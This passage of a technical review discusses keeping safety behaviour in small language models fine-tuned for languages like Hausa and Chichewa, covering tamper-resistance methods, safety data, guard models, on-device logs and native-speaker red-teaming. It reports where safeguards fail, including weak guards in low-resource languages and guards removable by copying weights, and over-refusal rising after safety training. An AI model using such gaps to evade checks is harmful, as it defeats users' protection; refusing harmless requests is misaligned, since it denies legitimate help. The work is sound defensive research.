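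A defence that survives 64 steps of fine-tuning may not survive the longer training used to teach a model a language, even when the person adapting the model means no harm. If each step uses 16 examples, 64 steps cover about 1,000 examples, which is the size of the datasets in the multilingual study by Hawkins and colleagues. The Chichewa project trained on about 1.7 billion tokens, counting repeated passes, which is more than five times as much text as O'Brien's team used in its longest attempt to restore the filtered knowledge.

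Published tests provide little evidence of how a protected model would respond to harmless training in Hausa or Chichewa. The main experiments with TAR, SEAM and Deep Ignorance use English. TamperBench includes French, but only harmful, machine-translated examples. On average, training on these raised the models' harmfulness score to 0.76, compared with 0.82 for similar training in English. This fits the earlier finding by Poppi and colleagues that harmful training in one language weakens refusal in others.

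Developers could test whether a model keeps refusing after harmless fine-tuning in local languages, and could also train it to do so. The designs of TAR and PATCHER do not require the simulated fine-tuning to be harmful. A developer could fine-tune copies of its model on harmless text in a dozen languages, record how the weights change, and train the original to keep refusing after each of those changes. The developer would know roughly what to simulate, because people who adapt models publish many of their training methods and have no reason to evade the defence. The simulations would have to be much longer than TAR's 64 steps and so would need more computation, which PATCHER is meant to reduce by reusing one recorded change.

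The developer would also need to measure refusal in the local language before training the model to preserve it. On average, the models Aziz and colleagues tested failed to refuse more than half of harmful requests in low-resource languages, and a defence that preserved their behaviour would preserve those failures too. A defence built around English refusals might also do nothing about requests that the model learns to understand only during fine-tuning.

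## What the people adapting a model can do to keep its safeguards

Most people who adapt a model to Hausa or Javanese want it to stay safe, so they can use methods that would be useless against someone trying to remove the safeguards. These include the repairs for honesty and compression described earlier. They can also add safety examples to their training data, combine the weights of several models, or limit how fine-tuning changes the weights. These methods don't always work, and in one experiment, training on safe refusals made small models easier to misuse.

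### Safety examples in the local language

If the training data contains no refusals, the people adapting the model can add some. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) did this for Hausa in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*. They used Google Translate to translate 10,000 prompts and answers from an English safety dataset. Human editors corrected 3,000 of the translations for grammar, meaning, formality and local detail, and the other 7,000 were left uncorrected. The editors had to restore the harmful intent of some examples because machine translation softens harmful language.

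The team used LoRA on two data-centre graphics cards to train Qwen2.5 7B, once on the corrected examples and once on all 10,000. They then trained each version again with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. They used Google's Gemini to grade the results on 500 harmful and 200 harmless Hausa prompts. All scores are out of 100.

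| Version | Harmless prompts wrongly refused | Helpfulness on harmless prompts | Language quality on harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.6 | 25.6 | 2.1 |
| 3,000 corrected examples | 40.5 | 18.0 | 23.8 |
| All 10,000 examples | 24.5 | 26.0 | 35.0 |
| 3,000 examples, then DPO | 11.0 | 25.5 | 2.3 |
| All 10,000 examples, then DPO | 11.0 | 23.5 | 3.6 |

Gemini rated every answer to a harmful prompt as safe, even those from the original model, so the study can't show whether training reduced harm. When asked how to steal candles from a shop, the original model produced a garbled description of the shop, which counted as a refusal. Aziz and colleagues counted refusals more strictly and found that the same model mostly failed to refuse in low-resource languages.

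Training on the corrected examples made refusals more fluent but quadrupled wrongful refusals. Adding the uncorrected examples improved both scores, but this doesn't show that raw translations are as good as corrected ones. The team didn't train a version on 3,000 raw translations or 10,000 corrected ones, which would have separated the effect of quality from that of quantity.

Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that DPO teaches a model when to refuse but makes it less fluent. However, both DPO versions scored almost the same as the original model, and some of their published answers are nearly identical to the original's. DPO may simply have undone most of the earlier training.

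Made-up answers could also score well for helpfulness. Dahu is a Hausa food made from millet, but the version trained on all 10,000 examples described it as an organisation that looks after animals. Gemini rated that answer helpful and high in quality, though a Hausa speaker would probably have noticed the mistake at once.

Safety training worked much better on a model that already handled the local languages. Azmi and colleagues fine-tuned Sailor2 8B, the least safe model in their Indonesian tests, on 2,014 harmful prompts in formal Indonesian with safe answers from GPT-4o. They used LoRA and made one pass through the data. Out of 500 test prompts in each language variety, unsafe answers fell:

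- from 201 to 35 in formal Indonesian;
- from 164 to 29 in colloquial Indonesian;
- from 196 to 45 in Javanese;
- from 178 to 45 in Sundanese.

The benefit carried over to Javanese and Sundanese, related languages that were not in the training data. Scores on six Indonesian ability tests changed by less than one point.

These results probably overstate the improvement somewhat, because the training and test prompts came from the same collection and GPT-4o both wrote the example answers and graded the results. The team also didn't test over-refusal. The improvement varied by type of request. In formal Indonesian, unsafe answers to malicious requests fell from 39 to 1, but those involving misinformation fell only from 33 to 15. A few examples can teach a model to refuse to help with a crime, but avoiding false claims often also takes factual knowledge.

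Safety training in English carries over less reliably. *AI Safety Lost in Translation* (Wu and Brandao, 2026) compared English-only and bilingual safety training for Italian, using small Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models. English-only training sometimes failed to improve safety in Italian and made some models worse. Bilingual training repeatedly did worse than other methods. Changing the prompt was generally effective, and an app maker can easily try it. Italian has plenty of digital text, so a shortage of training data is unlikely to explain these results.

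### Building many examples from templates

Few projects can pay native speakers to write thousands of harmful prompts, and language models often refuse to translate them. *How I Aligned Your Model* describes an automated alternative:

1. A language model replaces the words that make an English prompt harmful with a labelled gap, such as "illicit substance".
2. It translates the rest of the sentence, which is now harmless.
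3. It fills the gap with harmful terms in the new language, and separately with harmless ones. Some versions use local groups, places or events.
4. A second model rejects prompts that no longer make sense or have the wrong label.

The harmless versions are meant to stop a model from learning to refuse requests that only sound harmful. The team expanded 2,000 English prompts into training data in 44 languages. They fine-tuned several models on refusals, helpful answers to the harmless prompts and general instructions, then applied DPO to each fine-tuned model's own answers.

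The table shows results for four chat models on separate multilingual test prompts. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Harmful help: before | Fine-tuned | After DPO | Harmless prompts refused: before | Fine-tuned | After DPO | Maths accuracy: before | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 10.3 | 13.4 | 6.3 | 63.3 | 51.4 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 2.3 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 23.2 | 13.5 | 6.0 | 80.2 | 72.4 |
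| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5 | 4.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 28.4 | 19.8 | 83.0 | 76.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 14.1 | 5.3 | 84.0 | 68.5 |

Three of the models gave harmful help much less often, and they improved nearly as much in languages missing from the training data as in the others. But Olmo refused seven times as many prompts labeled harmless as before. Some of those refusals were reasonable, since human reviewers agreed with only 65% of the harmless labels. On a separate test of over-refusal, Llama's refusal rate rose from 4.6% to 24.8%, although the team thinks about a fifth of that test's prompts deserve a refusal.

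All four models also became worse at mathematics. The team suspects that poor general instruction data caused this, so someone adapting a model might avoid part of the loss by mixing in better examples.

The method also worked on a base model, which matters for projects like the Chichewa one. After both steps, the base version of Apertus 8B gave harmful help 1.5% of the time, almost the same as the retrained chat version. Generating the data took models of 31 and 120 billion parameters, but anyone can now download it. Human reviewers checked examples in only 11 languages, most of which had just one or two reviewers, so a team should have its own speakers read a sample before using the data.

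### When safe refusals made models less safe

*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment that compromised safety. The researchers tried to teach small models to refuse the way a stronger model does, using knowledge distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one.

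The researchers gave about 28,000 harmful or sensitive prompts in ten languages to OpenAI's o1-mini and collected its answers. They then used LoRA to fine-tune three chat models on those answers, making two passes through the data. They tested the models on a different set of 3,150 prompts in ten languages, including Swahili and Javanese, which weren't in the training data. GPT-4o labelled each answer safe, unsafe or, if it was irrelevant or made no sense, invalid.

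| Model | Unsafe answers before (%) | After training on all answers (%) | After training on simple refusals only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5 | 13.9 | 5.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0 | 21.6 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7 | 8.3 | 4.0 |

Gemma, the smallest model, became four times as likely to give an unsafe answer. The increase was large in every group of languages, from 2.9% to 16.9% in high-resource ones and from 7.2% to 25.3% in low-resource ones. Repeated runs with different random seeds confirmed the rises for Gemma and Qwen. Llama's rise could easily be chance, but the model gave fewer safe answers and more invalid ones. Training all of Gemma's weights instead of using LoRA produced nearly the same rate of unsafe answers (19.8%), and three larger models also became less safe.

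Before safety training, 87% of Qwen's Swahili answers were invalid. Training reduced that share by about ten percentage points, but unsafe answers rose by a similar amount, as the model became better at Swahili without learning to refuse in it.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that three causes combined:

- Many of o1-mini's answers weren't plain refusals. By a rough automated count, 33% were "boundary" answers, which discuss a sensitive subject carefully without giving harmful help. A small model may learn to engage with such subjects without learning where to stop.
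- The small models may have copied and magnified o1-mini's own weaknesses. It gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of the test prompts.
- Narrow training may have made the models forget earlier safety training. Their mathematics scores also fell, by between 4.6 and 7.8 points.

Only the first explanation has been tested directly. When the team kept only the simple refusals, Llama and Qwen became safer than they were originally, and Gemma's increase shrank by more than half. But this also removed about 40% of the training examples. A smaller dataset might have done less damage whatever it contained, and the team didn't check this by removing the same number of examples at random. Mathematics scores stayed low after the filtering, which suggests that forgetting is a separate problem.

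How safe the model is to begin with may matter too. Sailor2 was so unsafe before safety training that the training could hardly make it worse, whereas Gemma 2 started out fairly safe. Someone who adapts a model that already refuses well should therefore test whether extra safety examples help.

### Combining the weights of several models

Another way to keep safeguards is to blend the adapted model with a safer one, as Zamir and colleagues did for Chichewa:

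M = G_base + α(G_chat − G_base) + β(E − G_base)

G_base and G_chat are Google's base and chat models, E is the base model after Chichewa training, and M is the merged model. The first bracket is the change made by chat training, including any safety behaviour, and the second is the change made by Chichewa training. The team used α = 0.4 and β = 0.6. If one weight is 0.10 in the base model, 0.20 in the chat model and 0.40 in the Chichewa model, the merged weight is 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.32.

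On ToxiGen, a toxicity benchmark where higher scores are better, Google's 4-billion-parameter chat model scored 81.5. The Chichewa model scored 42.5 before merging and 77.6 after. Merging also recovered about half of the loss on a test of social bias. All these tests were in English and none measured refusal, so they don't show whether the merged model refuses harmful requests in Chichewa.

The team chose the blend based on ability scores. Chichewa scores were highest at β = 0.7 and English scores at β = 0.3, while 0.6 gave the best average. Making more blends requires no further training, so a team could also test several for refusal and consider safety when choosing. Someone who used LoRA on a chat model can do something similar by multiplying the LoRA update by, say, 0.6 before merging it. This moves every weight 60% of the way from its original value to its fine-tuned one.

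Shin and Hwang (2026), in *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*, combined two fine-tuned copies of a chat model, varying the blend by layer. They fine-tuned one copy on 70,000 to 80,000 examples in the local language and the other on 2,000 English safety examples. They then measured how much each layer had changed in each copy, relative to the other layers. They took each layer from the copy where it had changed relatively more, or averaged the two versions if the relative changes were nearly equal.

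The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers from Llama 3.1 8B, according to the more accurate of their two automatic judges.

| Language | Original | Language training only | Safety training only | Both datasets mixed | Layers combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 36.1 | 54.8 | 12.4 | 35.9 | 11.8 |
| Bengali | 36.6 | 36.9 | 16.6 | 22.2 | 24.8 |
| Telugu | 42.8 | 41.8 | 24.9 | 33.3 | 24.5 |
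| Swahili | 14.7 | 17.8 | 10.3 | 12.7 | 13.6 |

Combining layers gave the lowest rates in Korean and Telugu, while mixing the datasets did slightly better in Bengali and Swahili. With Qwen3 8B, combining layers lowered the average rate from 32.3% after language training to 21.5%, but it didn't help in Swahili.

The Swahili figures are hardly usable because the two judges disagreed widely. One rated 14.7% of the original Llama's answers unsafe and the other 55.9%. On a sample of 50, they agreed with human graders only 70% and 64% of the time, respectively.

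Shin and Hwang report that combining layers preserved general ability, but their language training had added little. Llama's average reading score rose only from about 55% to 56%, and its mathematics score fell. The Chichewa project gained far more from its training, and it is unclear how much of a gain that large would remain after combining layers.

### Limiting what fine-tuning can change

SafeLoRA, a 2024 method, corrects the fine-tuning update after ordinary LoRA training. As Vishnubhotla and colleagues describe it, SafeLoRA treats the difference between a developer's chat and base weights as the model's safety directions. It compares each update with its projection onto those directions and replaces the update with the projection if the two differ too much.

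Suppose a model has two weights and chat training changed only the first. Fine-tuning on Hausa then changes the weights by (0.3, 0.4). Projecting this update keeps only the change to the first weight, (0.3, 0). The cosine similarity between the original update and its projection is 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6. This is below a threshold of 0.7, so SafeLoRA would use the projected update, (0.3, 0).

This method needs only the developer's base and chat weights, with no safety examples or further training. But in the example, the discarded 0.4 might have been what the model learned about Hausa. Projection also ignores whether an update moves towards the chat model or away from it, so an update of (−0.3, 0.4) would become (−0.3, 0), which moves the model back towards the base model. The difference between the chat and base weights also includes everything else that chat training taught, such as how to format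 an answer.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested SafeLoRA independently and report a trade-off between safety and performance on the new task. The choice of safety test and judge can change the conclusion about SafeLoRA, as it can for ordinary fine-tuning. SafeLoRA and a similar method, SaLoRA, had been hard to compare because their developers used different layers, training settings, harmful questions and judges. The independent tests used English data, and a model adapted to a new language could lose more of the useful learning from fine-tuning.

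### A routine for a team with one graphics card

Suppose a team wants to adapt the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 chat model to answer health questions in Hausa. The team has one graphics card, three Hausa speakers and 5,000 questions with answers. In the steps below, "evidence" means at least one experiment supports the step, though usually in another language, and "judgement" means the step is a reasonable guess.

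1. Write the tests first. The speakers write 200 harmful requests that users might plausibly make, 200 harmless requests with similar wording, and 100 questions the model can't answer, such as the dose of an invented brand. They write in Hausa, translate everything into English, and keep all of it out of the training data. *Evidence for testing all three kinds of question; judgement for the numbers.*

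2. Test the original chat model in both languages, compressed the way the app will use it. The speakers sort the Hausa answers to harmful requests into refusals, harmful help, other harmless answers and confused answers. Reading 500 answers at one a minute takes a little over eight hours, and the speakers should be free to skip upsetting ones. *Evidence, since automatic judges did badly in Swahili and a simple safe-or-unsafe count hides confusion.*

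3. Add about 300 short refusals to the 5,000 training examples, along with 300 helpful answers to harmless requests that sound risky and 200 "I don't know" answers to questions the model gets wrong. Write two-thirds of these in Hausa and the rest in English. *Evidence for mixing in safety examples and for preferring simple refusals; judgement for the amounts and the split between languages.* Guo and colleagues restored refusal with far fewer, but only in English.

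4. Train with LoRA at a gentle setting and save a copy after every pass through the data. Test each copy on a part of the safety set as well as on health questions. *Evidence for testing each pass, because harm can rise and then fall. The evidence for the gentle setting is mixed, as it helped Gemma in English but not in Hindi.* One card is enough. Vishnubhotla's team ran all its fine-tuning on a single 80 GB card, including models twice this size.

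5. If refusal has weakened, multiply the LoRA addition by 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 and test each version before collecting more data. *Judgement, based on the Chichewa merging results.*

6. Compress the chosen version, add the prompt the app will use, and repeat the full test on that exact file. Test it in Hausa, in English, and in the mixture of the two that people actually type. *Evidence, because damage from both fine-tuning and compression can appear in one language and not in another.*

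7. Compare the new answers with the original model's answers, request by request, and decide whether to release. *Evidence for comparing them in pairs; judgement for the limits below.*

For the last step, let b be the number of harmful requests for which only the new version gives harmful help, and c the number for which only the original did. Chance alone rarely makes b − c larger than 2√(b + c), so the team should stop the release if the difference is larger than that in any language. The team can apply the same rule to wrongly refused harmless requests and invented answers.

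Here is an imaginary result for the 200 harmful requests in Hausa:

| Answer | Original model | Adapted model |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 60 | 110 |
| Harmful help | 50 | 65 |
| Other harmless answer | 20 | 10 |
| Confused | 70 | 15 |

Suppose the adapted model gives harmful help with 30 requests for which the original didn't, and no longer does so with 15 others. The net increase of 15 exceeds the limit of 2√45, or about 13.4, so the team should stop. Counting only refusals and harmful help, the model now refuses 63% of the time, up from 55%, so refusal hasn't clearly weakened. But the model understands more requests, and users would get more harmful help than before. The team probably needs to add more Hausa refusals to the training rather than train less on Hausa.

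An adapted model can pass this comparison and still be unsafe if the original model was unsafe. In this example, the original gave harmful help with a quarter of the requests, which is far too many for a health app. The team should also set an absolute limit on harmful answers before it sees any results, and a single answer that could seriously injure someone, such as an overdose for a child, should stop the release. Even if the model gives no harmful answers to 200 requests, its true rate could still be about 1.5%.

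If more than about a fifth of the answers are confused, the refusal figures mean little and the model isn't ready for users. After any failed test, the speakers should write some new questions for the next round, because the team will have adjusted the model to the old ones.

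## What can be checked on the device and by its users

A fine-tuned model can pass every test before release and still give a dangerous answer to a question the tests didn't cover. On a phone with no network, neither the model's developer nor the people who fine-tuned it see that answer. The app can still check requests and answers, and people nearby can read samples of what the model wrote.

### What a guard model reads and returns

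A guard model is a separate, usually smaller model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. An app can run it on the user's request before the main model starts, on the answer before the user sees it, or on both. If the guard labels the text unsafe, the app shows a fixed message instead.

Qwen3Guard, one of the smallest multilingual guards, comes in versions with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) explains that the guard takes a list of harm categories, the conversation so far and the text to classify. The guard returns a label (safe, controversial or unsafe) and a category such as violence or self-harm. If the text is the main model's answer, the guard also indicates whether that model refused. The app maker decides whether to treat "controversial" as safe or unsafe.

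The categories include crime, sexual content, personal information and hate speech, but not mistaken medical advice, so an answer that gives the wrong dose of a malaria drug would probably count as safe.

An ordinary guard can check only a finished answer, so the app has to either hold the text back until then or show it and perhaps withdraw it later. Another version of Qwen3Guard labels each token as the main model writes it, and flags the answer only when it labels two in a row as harmful. In about 86% of the 813 answers tested, the first flag fell in the sentence where human annotators thought the harm began.

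### Small guards in low-resource languages

Qwen3Guard supports 119 languages, but Chinese, English and Korean make up 58% of its safety training examples, and all languages outside the top 13 together make up less than 6%.

The table gives F1 scores on a test of harmful prompts. F1 falls when a guard misses harm or flags harmless text, and a perfect guard scores 100. "Controversial" counts as unsafe in every column except the last, which gives the scores if the app treats it as safe.

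| Qwen3Guard version | English | Indonesian | 30 less common languages | The same 30, "controversial" treated as safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 90.2 | 68.2 | 72.2 | 37.5 |
| 4 billion | 91.6 | 73.8 | 79.8 | 40.7 |
| 8 billion | 92.1 | 75.3 | 83.9 | 43.9 |

The smallest Qwen3Guard's score can roughly halve depending on whether "controversial" is treated as safe or unsafe, and the better choice varies between tests. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), which introduces another 0.6-billion-parameter guard, reports multilingual results in which the smallest Qwen3Guard did slightly better with "controversial" treated as safe (82.6 against 79.9). An average over 30 languages can also hide a very poor score in one of them.

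*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested guards on about 1,000 prompts in each of ten African languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Yoruba. The test includes both harmless and harmful prompts about each local situation, so a guard couldn't succeed by recognising a sensitive topic alone. Nearly half of the guards scored 53.1 or less, when random guessing would score about 50. Llama Guard and WildGuard tended to miss harm, while the others tended to flag harmless prompts. The paper doesn't name Qwen3Guard among the guards tested, so it is still uncertain how well Qwen3Guard works in Hausa or Amharic.

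General chat models often did better than the specialised guards. A 9-billion-parameter model adapted for African languages scored 90.6. Tiny Aya Earth, a regional version of Cohere's small model, scored 75.5. Its score rose to 86.8 after fine-tuning on AfriGuard prompts paired with suitable answers.

A phone could use its main model to classify each request before answering it, which would take no extra memory. This might work even in a model that has stopped refusing, because Aziz and colleagues found that models often detect harm in requests they go on to answer. But if fine-tuning has damaged the model's recognition of harm, the check will have the same fault.

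Azime and colleagues also trained a guard with 0.27 billion parameters, and report that it competes with models up to 30 times larger. That makes it the most promising of these guards for a cheap phone in Africa. However, a language model generated both its training and test prompts, and real users' messages may be harder to classify.

*SEALGuard* (Shan, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes two guard models for Southeast Asia, with 7 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, trained on ten languages including Burmese, Khmer and Lao. The 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 caught 58.8% of harmful prompts in English but 49.6% of their machine translations. On the full test, the larger SEALGuard model had an F1 of 98.1 and the smaller one had 97.3.

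Those scores probably overstate how well the guards would perform in ordinary use. In both the training and the test data, every harmless prompt came from Alpaca and every harmful one from other collections, so a guard could score well by learning to recognise which collection a prompt came from.

In *SEA-Guard*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2026) warned about such shortcuts and removed training examples that a simple word-counting program could label with confidence. Their guards for eight languages have 4, 8 and 12 billion parameters. They consider general models of about half a billion parameters too unreliable to build a guard on, because a guard built on one can easily miss nearly all harm. The small AfriGuard model is some evidence against a strict size limit, but a tiny guard still needs to be tested in each language before anyone assumes it works there.

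### Translating before classifying

Good classifiers exist mostly for English, so an app could translate each message into English before classifying it. The August 2026 review by Lemofouet and colleagues reports that this works better than multilingual classifiers for most low-resource languages. The claim is based on one study, *Translate, then Detect* (Bell, Sánchez and colleagues, 2025), whose results are more mixed.

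Bell and colleagues looked for toxic language, such as insults and hate speech, rather than harmful requests. The best translation-based method beat the best off-the-shelf classifier in 13 of 16 languages. Seven languages had a classifier trained on the same kind of text in that language, and translation beat it in only three. Translation's advantage was also smaller in languages with less digital text and worse translation, the ones that most need help. Another comparison fits the review's claim better. In six of seven low-resource languages, translating the text and then using a simple classifier beat using Llama 3.1 8B as the judge.

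The team chose the best translator for each language from candidates that included GPT-4o, which no phone can run offline. Chat models also refused to translate some toxic messages, so the classifier never received them. An app could treat such a refusal as a warning. Fine-tuning Llama for translation reduced these refusals but could make detection worse in low-resource languages.

Translation errors also carry through to every later step, as Zamir and colleagues point out in their work on Inuktitut. They still recommend translation over training a model in this Inuit language because it has so little text. Machine translation into Hausa softened harmful language, and translation out of Hausa might do the same and make a threat look harmless. The method seems worth trying if the phone already has a good translator for the language.

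### The cost in memory and time

At 4 bits per weight plus scales, the main 4-billion-parameter model takes about 2.25 GB. The same arithmetic gives the extra memory for each kind of check:

| Addition | Parameters (billions) | Extra memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| AfriGuard's small guard | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Smallest Qwen3Guard | 0.6 | 0.34 |
| Smaller SEALGuard | 1.5 | 0.84 |
| NLLB, a translation model in Bell's study | 3.3 | 1.86, plus a classifier |
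| Smallest SEA-Guard | 4 | 2.25 |

A 4-billion-parameter guard model would double the memory needed for weights on phones that can barely hold the main model. The smallest Qwen3Guard needs 0.64 GB at 8 bits, which is feasible on an 8 GB phone. Rounding the weights may also change a guard's labels, just as it changes refusals.

The time a model needs grows roughly in proportion to its number of parameters. If the main model reads 50 tokens a second and writes 5, a 200-token answer takes 40 seconds, about as long as EaseHealth took. A guard model with 0.6 billion parameters would then read about 333 tokens a second and write about 33. Its instructions might take 400 tokens and the question 100.

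- Checking the question means reading 500 tokens.
- Checking the answer means reading 700, because the guard needs the instructions and the question again.
- Reading all 1,200 takes 3.6 seconds, and writing two verdicts of ten tokens each takes 0.6.

The guard adds about 4 seconds to a 40-second wait. A 4-billion-parameter guard would add 28.

Published figures are roughly similar. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026) notes that current guards take seconds on an ordinary processor. *MobileGrail* (Zhang, Li and Chen, 2026) reports a median of 4.7 seconds for a 4-bit guard on the Snapdragon 8 Elite, a high-end phone chip. That guard has a different task, monitoring AI agents that operate a phone's screen. A health worker's phone would also usually be slower.

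### Who can switch the guard off

The app maker decides whether to include a guard and whether to let users turn it off in the settings. Anyone who can copy the model file out of the app can run it in another program without the guard. A guard can therefore protect a nurse who doesn't want to remove it, but it won't stop someone who does.

A nurse may want the guard turned off if it raises too many false alarms. *SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) built several checks around a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. In an English test, the whole system blocked 88% of harmful prompts, while the model alone blocked 69%, but the system also blocked 10.5% of harmless prompts. If 10 out of 1,000 requests at a clinic were harmful, the system would block about 9 harmful requests and 104 harmless ones at those rates, so more than nine in ten alarms would be false. A clinic should measure the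 share of false alarms on its own questions before it makes a guard compulsory.

### Checking for false answers

Zhou and colleagues tried to catch invented facts by having the model answer the same question several times and comparing the answers. If they disagree, the answer is probably invented. In a test where 16% of the answers were false, the method rated a randomly chosen false answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That is not accurate enough to rely on for checking a dose. Generating five extra answers at 40 seconds each would also add more than three minutes.

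The method can't catch an error that the model makes consistently. If the model learned a wrong dose from a mistranslated leaflet during fine-tuning, all its answers may agree on that dose.

Comparing an answer with a trusted text works better. When Zhou and colleagues included the passage the model had used in their final check, the check was right about whether to release the answer 96% of the time, compared with 69.5% without the passage. Some offline apps already carry a library of reference texts, so this is practical. But the small model itself judges whether the passage supports the answer, the test was in English, and the check needs an up-to-date passage on the subject.

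### Records on the phone

An offline app can recover part of a hosted service's oversight by keeping its own log. Zhou and colleagues record each decision with the request, the time, the rule or classifier responsible, the evidence it used and the outcome. Their log includes requests that pass as well as those the system blocks, so it also covers any harmful requests the guard missed.

A clinician, teacher or farming cooperative could then read a random sample. If a share p of all answers is bad, the chance that n random answers include at least one bad one is:

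1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one answer in 100 is bad, a reviewer who reads 100 answers has a 63% chance of seeing at least one bad answer, and a reviewer who reads 300 has a 95% chance. If one in 1,000 is bad, reading 300 answers gives only a 26% chance. At a minute each, 300 answers take five hours, which is a lot to ask of a district nurse every month. Reading every flagged answer and a smaller random sample of the rest would be a better use of the time.

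Some offline projects, such as EaseHealth and HelpMum Africa, already record assessments or synchronise when a phone reconnects. These features don't ensure that a clinician regularly reads the answers, which is how a wrong dose would be caught.

The log can put people in danger. It may show who asked about abortion, a violent husband or a banned political party, and families often share phones, so a relative could read it. Guard labels add to the danger by making sensitive entries easier to find. Qwen3Guard, for example, has a category for "politically sensitive topics", so anyone who seized a phone with labelled logs could search for entries with that label in seconds.

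An app maker can lower the risk by deleting text after a week or two, by storing only counts, or by sending an answer for review only when the user chooses to. Each of these makes the log less useful. For example, a count of refusals could show that an update has changed the model, but not that an answer gave the wrong dose. Where authorities are hostile, the safest choice is probably to keep no text and rely on volunteers who test the app with invented questions.

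### Testing by native speakers

Volunteers can also red-team the model, which means deliberately looking for failures. They can ask the kinds of questions the adapter tested before release, but in the finished app and on subjects the adapter didn't think of. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), a study of Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, found that GPT-4o Mini's refusal rate was 46 percentage points lower in Yoruba than in English. It recommends reporting comprehension alongside refusal.

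Azime and colleagues also found that many replies to harmful AfriGuard prompts failed to help only because they were incomplete or badly written. Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model, scored 24.2 out of 100 for language quality in the African languages, compared with 67.4 in English. A guard model that checks only for harmful content may pass such replies, but a native speaker would immediately see that the app was useless.

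Local knowledge matters as much as language when testing a model. Lemofouet and colleagues cite 2025 work by Inuwa-Dutse in which OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b produced Hausa text describing toxic local products as safe for people. An English test set is unlikely to include those products, and a translator may not know their names.

AfriGuard shows what a careful exercise involves. A language model drafted situations and prompts, partly to reduce people's contact with disturbing material. Three people from each country checked whether the situations were realistic, and three native speakers labelled each prompt as safe or unsafe. Participants gave written consent, received training and support, could take breaks, and earned more than the average daily wage in their country.

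For *SEA-Guard*, Tasawong and colleagues paid 32 native speakers 18 dollars an hour to review 100 training examples each. About 8% of the examples were poor in both writing and labelling, mostly in Burmese. At 18 dollars an hour, it would cost 540 dollars in total for three speakers to review 300 answers each, spending two minutes per answer. Many funded projects could afford this, though not every volunteer group could.

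*Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) describes Swahili material that Kenya's AI safety institute contributed to an international testing exercise. The material, which native speakers reviewed, tested whether AI agents would assist fraud or leak sensitive information while using tools. It didn't test whether a chat assistant refuses harmful requests in Swahili, so someone adapting a model can't treat it as evidence of that. Swahili was also one of the three languages in which automated judges disagreed most with human judges, which is another reason to pay people to read the answers.

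### When someone finds a flaw after release

If a midwife discovers that the app doubles the dose of a common drug, she has to tell the app maker, who has to fix the fault and test the new version. Nobody can recall the old copies, so the app maker then has to announce the problem and persuade people to install the replacement. Whether anyone has a duty to report the fault depends on the law.

At 1 megabit a second, a 2.25 GB replacement model takes five hours to download, a 0.34 GB guard takes 45 minutes, and a small file of rules takes about a second. Zhou and colleagues keep their rules separate from the model so that they can change them without retraining it. An app built this way could quickly block all questions about the drug and tell users to ask a supervisor, while whoever adapted the model works on a proper repair. A rule that looks for the drug's name will miss unusual spellings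 and local brands, so it can only be temporary.

Many phones will also update late. If 30% of the phones with the old version connect and update each week, 24% still have it after four weeks (0.7⁴ = 0.24). The share could be higher in the places with the fewest doctors, because phones there often stay offline longest. People who received the app from a friend on a memory card may not get the announcement either. An app could stop working after a set date unless someone updates it, but a remote clinic might then lose its assistant because of a broken phone mast.

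The weights on a phone change only when the model is updated, so gradual damage comes from a series of re-tuned versions. If the refusal rate falls by three points each time, every comparison with the previous version may look like noise, yet after five versions the loss is 15 points. Developers who re-tune the model should therefore compare each new version with the original model as well as the previous one.

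### What goes undetected

The table summarises what each measure can find.

| Measure | Harmful request or answer | False answer | Change after re-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model | Often in major languages, unreliably in many others | Rarely | Only if the number of flags changes clearly |
| Repeated answers | No | Sometimes, if the answers disagree | No |
| Comparison with a reference text | No | Usually, if the library covers the subject | Only for facts in the library |
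| Sampled review | If it is common enough | If the reviewer knows the right answer | If the samples are large |
| Testing by native speakers | If they think to try it | If they know the subject | If they repeat the same questions |

A rare false answer can get past all of these checks. For example, a mother might ask about a local brand of syrup, and the model might reply fluently and politely with the same wrong dose every time. The guard wouldn't flag the answer because nothing in it looks harmful, the library doesn't mention the brand, and the testers never asked about it. A reviewer might read the answer a month later, after the mother has already acted on it.

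The measures also all fail when everyone involved shares the same mistaken belief, for instance that a traditional remedy is safe for infants. None of them applies to a copy of the model that someone runs outside the app.

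## Responsibility at release, on model hubs and in law

An app's checks protect only the people who use that app. Developers, model hubs and governments can act before a model reaches anyone's phone, but they have little control over copies people have already downloaded.

### Testing the worst case before release

Developers of open-weight models usually report how often a model refuses harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that these results cover only the released version, which anyone can then change. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss, these OpenAI researchers tried to build and test the most dangerous version an outsider could make. They assumed an attacker with skilled staff and millions of dollars to spend on computing.

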